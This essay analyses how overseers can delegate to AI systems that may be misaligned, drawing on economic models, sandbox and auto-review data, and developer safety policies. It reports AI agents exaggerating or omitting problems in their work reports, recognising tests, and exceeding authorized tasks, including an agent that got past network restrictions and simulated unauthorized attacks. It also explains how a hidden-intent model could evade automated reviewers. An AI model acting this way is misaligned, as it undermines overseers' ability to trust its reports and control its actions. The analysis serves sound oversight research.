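Under the limits just described, the principal's possible gain is twice her possible loss in both groups, but the gain is 0.2 in the group where 40 percent benefit and 0.067 in the group where 70 percent do. Fudenberg and Liang show that she should delegate first in the groups whose share of beneficiaries is closest to one half. Their example has three age groups, and the last two columns of the table below follow from their formulas.

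| Age group | Share who benefit | Highest ratio of gain to loss she can approach | Weight on the worst case at which she stops using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 1.25 to 1 | 0.56 |

The lower limit can't exceed the group's average, so in the oldest group the patients a misaligned AI picks have at most a one-in-ten chance of benefit, and the principal loses at least 0.8 on each. In the youngest group the limit can be almost 4/9, which reduces the loss per patient to about 0.11. A principal who grows more cautious therefore withdraws the AI from the oldest patients first and the youngest last.

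The threshold for treatment is one half only because benefit and harm count equally here. If a wrong treatment did three times as much harm as a right one did good, treatment would be worthwhile only when the chance of benefit was above 75 percent. She should then delegate in a group where 90 percent of patients benefit before delegating in one where 40 percent do.

### Following advice only up to a point

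In Dworczak and Smolin's *Robust Trust* (2026), the principal keeps the decision and treats the AI as an adviser. With a known probability, the AI is aligned and honestly reports its beliefs. Otherwise it may report anything, and the principal wants the rule that guarantees the best average result. Dworczak and Smolin prove that every optimal rule amounts to a *trust region*, a set of reports that she takes at face value. If a report falls outside the region, she acts as if the AI had reported a belief on the region's edge.

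In their main example, a doctor decides whether to order further tests for a patient who may be sick. The AI reads an X-ray and reports the probability of sickness, and the doctor has her own estimate from an interview. If the two kinds of error are equally bad and every value of each estimate is equally likely, the trusted range is as follows:

| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
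|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None (she ignores the AI) |
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 |

In this example she orders tests when her own estimate and the AI's add up to at least 1. Suppose the AI is aligned with probability 0.9 and reports 0.98. She treats the report as 0.76, so she orders tests only if her own estimate is at least 0.24. If she trusted the AI completely, her own estimate would need to be only 0.02. When missing a sick patient is the worse error, the trusted range shifts upwards, and she becomes more sceptical of reassuring reports.

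### Why the doctor needs no promise

Under a cap, the principal learns the state from the agent's choice and then has to resist correcting that choice. The doctor isn't tempted to depart from the rule, because it already matches what she should believe.

A misaligned AI does the most harm by reporting a high probability when the patient is probably healthy and a low one when the patient is probably sick. At an alignment probability of 0.9, about 81 percent of reports above 0.76 are honest, and the honest ones average 0.88. The rest come from a misaligned AI whose true estimates average 0.25. The true estimates behind all these reports average 0.76, so the receiver would choose to act on 0.76 anyway.

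More generally, Dworczak and Smolin prove that a receiver doesn't need to commit to a decision rule in advance when she can't tell whether an AI is honest or has interests directly opposed to hers. Their proof covers cases with finitely many possible reports and private signals, and also the two-state case.

The argument requires the misaligned AI to spread its false reports over the extreme values in the right proportions. If it always used a report of exactly 0.76 to alarm the doctor, a report of 0.98 would have to be honest, and she would want to believe it. The AI could then exploit her by reporting 0.98. So a doctor who thinks she has spotted such a pattern still benefits from a fixed rule. Dworczak and Smolin recommend that users write down their rules in advance instead of judging each case informally. They cite evidence that wrong suggestions from an AI made even experienced radiologists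 less accurate.

### How likely must alignment be?

When there are only two possible states, an AI's advice is useful only if the AI is more likely to be aligned than not. Suppose sick and healthy patients are equally common and the AI can always distinguish them. If it is misaligned half the time, and always reports the opposite of the truth when misaligned, a patient it reports as sick is equally likely to be sick or healthy, so the doctor learns nothing from the report.

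The threshold can be much lower when there are many states. Suppose a machine has a fault in one of ten parts, each equally likely, and a technician has time to check only one. If she guesses, she finds the fault 10 percent of the time. If she checks the part the AI names, her chance of finding it is at least the probability that the AI is aligned, whatever a misaligned AI does, so she gains from the advice once that probability exceeds 10 percent. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states the threshold lies between 1/N and one half, depending on what the AI knows.

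Many states don't help a principal who has only two possible actions and no information of her own. She should then follow either all of the advice or none of it, and the threshold is never below one half. This case allows a direct comparison with the treatment example. Fudenberg and Liang treat the weight on the worst case as a matter of preference, but suppose the principal sets it equal to the probability that the AI is misaligned. She then gains from a fully informed AI if alignment is more likely than this:

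| Safeguard | 40% benefit | 70% benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None: she follows every recommendation | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Quota | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quota and the best limit on inputs | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The quota lowers the threshold because the principal can count treatments across many patients, which she cannot do with a single decision. The low figures in the last row are less useful than they look. If the AI is aligned with probability 0.2, she gains only 0.0004 per patient in the first group, because the inputs must be so uninformative that the AI can hardly help. The calculation also assumes that whenever the AI is aligned, the data are as favourable as her limits allow.

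### Delegating some decisions but not all

An AI system may face many kinds of decisions, and the principal may have to choose which to hand over. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that she can rationally delegate every possible decision only under a very demanding condition. If she learned exactly what the AI believes and wants, she would have to agree with how it ranks any two options.

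Their example of a bet on rain shows why scope matters. The principal thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain. An AI that shares her aims forecasts either 60 or 40 percent, but its forecasts are too cautious, because rain always follows the first and never follows the second. She may buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains. If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, the AI buys only when it is going to rain. At any other price, the AI does what she would have done. She therefore never loses by delegating this decision.

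Now suppose someone offers her a ticket at 0.9, and the sale goes through only if the forecast is 60 percent. She would accept, because the ticket is certain to pay if the forecast is 60 percent. The AI would refuse, because it thinks the chance of rain is then only 60 percent. The proof by Herrmann and colleagues uses the same method. For any disagreement between the principal and the AI, it constructs a choice in which only that disagreement matters, and the principal does worse by delegating that choice.

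For a single kind of decision, a moderate difference in aims may do no harm. In another of their examples, a box contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal odds, and the principal may open it or leave it shut. If she decides herself, she opens it, and her expected payoff is 2. An agent first learns one amount that the box doesn't contain, so delegating to an agent with her aims would raise her expected payoff to 2.33. The agent in the example, however, values an open box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal odds. Delegating to this agent gives her an expected payoff of 1.92, so she should decide herself. But if the difference were anywhere between 1.5 less and 1 more, it would change none of the agent's decisions, and delegating would give her 2.33.

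An agent can also be worth using because it has better options, which Herrmann and colleagues call its *reach*. Suppose the principal can open three boxes that are worth 0.67 each on average if she decides well. An agent with the same beliefs and aims can open two more, which raises the average to 1.9. She would employ it even if it kept 1 from each box. Greater reach can also hurt her, since a capable system may have harmful options that she lacks, such as sophisticated manipulation.

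### Which assumptions fit present systems?

The three models differ in what the AI does and in what the principal has to know:

| Model | Role of the AI | What a misaligned AI does | What the principal must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Liang | Picks whom to treat | The most harm its limits allow | Each group's average benefit, and how much the data can reveal |
| Dworczak and Smolin | Advises | Sends the most harmful reports | The probability of alignment, and how often an honest AI would give each report |
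| Herrmann and colleagues | Decides | Pursues its own aims | Probabilities for its beliefs, its aims and the decisions it will face |

Present AI systems are probably neither perfectly aligned nor completely opposed. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a forum post, argues that they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. A system that behaves this way isn't trying to do as much harm as possible.

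In the treatment example, an AI that exaggerates every patient's need but still ranks the patients correctly gives the principal the full 0.4 under a quota of 40 percent. An AI that skips the work and picks patients at random yields −0.08, a much smaller loss than −0.4. Rules built for the worst case still protect the principal against such systems, but they may make her give up more of the benefit than she needs to. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work.

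The assumption that the probability of alignment is known is harder to defend. Dworczak and Smolin's doctor trusts reports up to 0.64 if she puts that probability at 0.75 and up to 0.76 if she puts it at 0.9, and she has no way within the model to find out which probability is right. A single probability for all tasks would also be misleading if the forum post is correct that the problems are concentrated in tasks that are hard to check. Herrmann and colleagues let the principal be unsure about the AI's aims, but she then needs probabilities for everything it might want and believe.

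To limit the inputs, the principal must know how much the data could reveal, though not what they do reveal. That is plausible for a few coarse variables, but much less so for clinical notes or images given to a general-purpose model, which may infer things from them that nobody anticipated. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that their bounds are abstract and suggest deriving them from the statistical properties of the data. The group averages must also be right. If only 20 percent of a group benefit and the quota is still 40 percent, even a perfectly aligned AI yields 0.

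Herrmann and colleagues' model assumes an AI system that behaves as if it has consistent beliefs and preferences, which they concede is rarely true of systems based on neural networks. They argue that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is ideally rational, opaque systems can only make the problem harder. The inference is reasonable, but their theorem doesn't cover such systems.

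All three main results also concern limits that the principal sets once, before she has seen how the AI performs. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) instead consider a principal who can't restrict the AI's options or punish it, but can run tests that it can't distinguish from real tasks. These tests expose a misaligned AI or make it behave. A principal could also start with a quota that puts little at stake and give the AI more influence if the results are good. But a misaligned AI that expected this could choose well until it had more influence, so good early results would be weaker evidence of alignment than they seem. Herrmann and colleagues add that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

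## Which kind of commitment can human overseers of AI systems keep?

The developer that trains an AI system, the firm that deploys it and the user who gives it a task all oversee it. They can try to fix in advance how the system reports to them (sender commitment), or they can fix in advance what it may do and how they will respond to it (receiver commitment).

If the first kind of commitment is achievable, it is worth more to overseers in the standard example, where full disclosure brings the principal's loss to zero and the best cap doesn't. AI also seems suited to it, because a developer can freeze a model, give it thousands of cases with known answers, and measure how its reports relate to the truth, while a prosecutor can't prove how he would have reported on a different case.

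The second kind doesn't require anyone to believe the system. A barrier that keeps it off the internet works the same way whether or not the system's reports are honest. But the barrier has to be secure, and the overseers have to keep it in place even when an exception would be convenient.

### Language models as senders

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) ran the standard example with eight language models as the agent. In each of 39,569 calls, a model received the state, its own bias and the payoff rule, then sent one message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. At the four positive values, the best cheap-talk equilibrium has seven, four, three and two messages, respectively.

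The models revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. On a scale from 0 (the messages carry no information) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged 0.96 at the smallest positive bias and 0.82 at the largest, compared with 0.53 and 0.18 in equilibrium. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. The models typically reported the state plus the bias, so at b = 0.12 a state of 0.40 became 0.52. Telling them to maximize their own payoff made almost no difference.

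A steady exaggeration does little harm to a principal who knows about it:

| What happens at b = 0.12 | Principal's expected loss |
|---|---|
| The agent plays the best cheap-talk equilibrium | 0.035 |
| She takes "state plus bias" at face value | 0.014 |
| She sets the best cap, 0.88 | 0.012 |
| She corrects the models' messages using past ones | about 0.002 |

The last figure follows from the models' own median loss, which exceeds b² by roughly the principal's loss. With senders like these, the principal gains almost nothing from commitment by either side.

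This may not last, because the models' behaviour isn't an equilibrium. Once she subtracts the bias, a model gains by exaggerating twice as much, like the investor's adviser, and her loss returns to 0.014. Nobody had trained these models on the game, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which agents learned by playing it and tended to reveal less as their bias grew. A developer that trains a sales assistant to increase purchases might produce the same effect unintentionally.

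Some models can already describe the vaguer strategy. When told how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, while the other four models almost never did. It is less clear whether the reasoning models worked out the intervals themselves. When given a wrong number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes returned to the correct intervals, so the others may have been reproducing a familiar formula.

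The experiment also gave the models no reason to be vague. Its receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages and the true states, so it responded to the model's overall pattern of reporting. This setup is closer to sender commitment than to cheap talk, and under sender commitment an agent with a constant bias does best by disclosing everything. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness benefits them.

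An overseer could copy that receiver. If she logs a fixed model's reports and later learns the truth, she can estimate the correction without any promise from the model. She would need answers she can verify, and she should let software make the correction because people can misjudge it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which human receivers gave biased messages too much weight, and others in which they discounted information too heavily.

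### Reports on real work

Most of what an AI agent tells its user is a description of what it has done rather than a number. An overseer can correct a number that is always exaggerated by the same amount, but she can't tell from a description which problems the agent left out.

Suppose an agent's work has a hidden flaw in 20 percent of tasks and the agent mentions half of these flaws. After a report with no warning, the chance of a flaw is 11 percent. If the next version of the agent mentions only a quarter of the flaws, the chance rises to 16 percent. An overseer who still relies on test results from the old version will trust clean reports too much.

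OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own assessment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found the new model more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The model also showed more signs of recognizing tests, so its behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to its behaviour in use. Monitoring its written reasoning worked less well in some tests. OpenAI had already reported a substantial decline of this kind for GPT-6 Astra, according to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026).

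So developers can fix a model's weights, but they can't yet show that this fixes how the model reports on real tasks. Some designers avoid relying on the model's reports. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program that reviews risky actions receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that adding the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorized.

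### Limits on what an agent may do

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control over the company's coding agent, Codex, which edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. A *sandbox* determines what the agent can do. By default, the agent can change files only in the current project and can't reach the internet. An *approval policy* determines when the agent must stop and ask the user. The sandbox is a delegation set that software enforces, and a request to go beyond it is like a proposal that the user may veto.

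The user can also switch both layers off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that frequent approval requests lead users to give the agent full access, write very broad standing permissions or approve commands they don't understand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of requests and began a quarter of interactive sessions with the requests turned off.

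Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer, for example, approves about 99 percent of the requests it receives. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the study never ran.

| Who stopped the dangerous command? | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automated reviewer | 137 |
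| Only the automated reviewer | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands, and the reviewer stopped 89 percent. Testers also became less careful, stopping about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and Anthropic was testing a product it sells. Even so, these problems can't easily explain such a large gap between the testers and the reviewer.

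In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a user who approves nearly everything has formal authority over the agent but little real authority. People who value control may keep the right to approve each step and still have little control over the agent.

Users pay more attention to larger questions. They rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, though many of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. This suggests that human overseers should choose the task and the limits, and step in when something looks wrong, rather than approve every command.

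In an illustrative sample from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex took 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. After those rejections, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Without the reviewer, the user would have had to answer 720 requests.

Automated reviewers still miss many cases in which an agent does more than the user wanted. OpenAI's reviewer missed 10 percent of constructed cases, and an earlier version of Anthropic's missed 17 percent of 52 real ones. With so few real cases, the true rate for Anthropic's reviewer could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. These figures also mostly describe agents that are trying to help the user. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because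 such a model could make requests that look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

The limits commit a user only if someone else controls them. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI sets the permitted sandbox modes and internet destinations centrally, so an employee in a hurry can't widen them. The firm can still change its policy, but the agent isn't interrupting the person who makes that decision.

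### When the agent doesn't respect the limit

A delegation set lists the actions an agent may take, on the assumption that it can't take any others. A sandbox comes close to enforcing that limit, but an instruction to stay within a certain scope doesn't, because it works only if the agent follows it.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose what it had done. The model therefore fell short on both kinds of commitment.

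Tests of an earlier model had given conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the opposite order in different simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, where GPT-6 Astra carried out an unauthorized simulated attack in 29.2 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent. The institute ran its tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the 48 percent figure also comes from a model without them. An agent with a perfect score on one such test may still exceed its limits elsewhere.

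In the standard example with b = 0.3 and a cap of 0.7, if the agent ignores the cap in a share q of cases, the principal's expected loss rises from 0.054 to 0.054 + 0.036q. At q = 0.29 the loss is 0.064, still below the 0.083 she would lose by deciding alone. A stricter cap wouldn't help, because the breaches don't depend on where she sets it.

None of the actions in the example is disastrous. Suppose instead that each task is worth 1 to the overseer and a breach loses her 1,000. Delegating is then worthwhile only if the agent breaks its limits in fewer than one task in 1,000. It takes about 300 test runs without a breach to rule out a breach rate of one in 100 with 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and the runs have to resemble real use.

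Training an agent to respect its scope can also make it give up too easily. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to balance this against staying in scope. A technical barrier eases that conflict because it limits what the agent can do, however persistent the agent is.

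Barriers can have gaps too. After one of its agents got past network restrictions, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models. It resumed training only after cutting off those models' internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. This removed a whole class of actions from the list, including any useful work that needed the internet.

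### Rules that developers set for themselves

Developers also set rules for their own decisions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at that level.

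OpenAI had started to act before it was sure whether Astra had reached the Critical level. In early August it said it couldn't rule this out, and it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused new training for two weeks after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that all this had delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

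These delays were expensive. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, and that Anthropic had just insisted that its safeguards made slowing down unnecessary. So a developer can follow a safety rule while a competitor carries on.

It is harder to say whether the rule bound OpenAI. The drug regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model sets a standard for someone else's product, whereas an AI developer writes its own standard, runs most of the tests, judges the results and earns the revenue. OpenAI can also still release a model that reaches the Critical level if it decides that the required safeguards are good enough.

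The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra raises the same doubt. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". If OpenAI had set that bar before the tests, it kept a commitment. If it decided after seeing the results, it did what it then thought best, as a principal without commitment would. GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months later and was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles, although reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI held back 6.1. It may well have been much better than 6.1 in this respect, but outsiders would need a published numerical standard to tell whether it met the bar that 6.1 missed.

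In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that other developers would continue during a pause, so pausing might only let less careful ones take the lead. Critics can respond that the new promise doesn't apply when competition is closest, which is when a developer has the most reason to accept weak safeguards.

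The argument for the change is a good reason not to rely on one developer's promise, but it doesn't make the weaker promise safer. Frankel and Kartik's bank faced the same pressure from competitors. Anthropic was also able to drop its pledge on its own, so the pledge had never been a commitment by the strict definition.

### What the law can add

A law can bind all competitors at once, and no single developer can repeal it. It can set the safety rule itself or require developers to keep the rules they write.

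California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) mostly takes the second approach. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Such a law makes it harder to break a rule quietly but not much harder to rewrite it. A developer that expects to miss its own threshold can raise the threshold first and explain why. Legislators could prevent this by letting a revision apply only to models whose training starts after the revision. Developers would lose some ability to correct a badly chosen threshold, which matters in a field that changes this fast.

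The penalty also has to exceed the developer's gain from breaking the rule divided by the chance of being caught. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and a $1 million penalty is less than a millionth of that. Most of the deterrence would have to come from publicity, lawsuits and the loss of customers.

### Using limits to get better reports

For now, technical limits are the commitment overseers can best keep, especially if the people who set them aren't the ones who find them inconvenient. But an overseer also needs reports to judge whether the work done within those limits is any good, and a rule for checking the reports can make them more honest.

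Suppose an agent fails to finish 20 percent of its tasks and admits half of these failures. The overseer loses 20 units if she accepts unfinished work and 1 unit each time she checks. She can believe the agent when it admits failure, because the admission goes against its interest in appearing successful. Its claims to have finished are false 11 percent of the time, so she loses an average of 2.2 units by accepting one. If she decides case by case, she checks every such claim and loses an average of 0.9 units per task.

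Now suppose the agent's training gives it a reward of 1 for a false claim she accepts, a penalty of 4 for one she exposes, and nothing for admitting failure. If she commits to checking a quarter of all claims at random, a false claim earns the agent −0.25 on average, so it does better to admit failure. Her checks then lower her payoff by only 0.2 per task on average.

The checks also never find anything, so the user will be tempted to stop. If she did, the agent would learn to make false claims again. A human reviewer would probably also grow careless, as Anthropic's testers did. Software can pick the tasks and run routine checks on a fixed schedule, in the same way each time, and an administrator can keep the user from turning it off.

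The scheme depends on training that penalizes claims exposed as false, and on checks that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary use. A model that recognizes tests could be honest only when it detects one. The overseer should therefore set the limits as if some reports were false.
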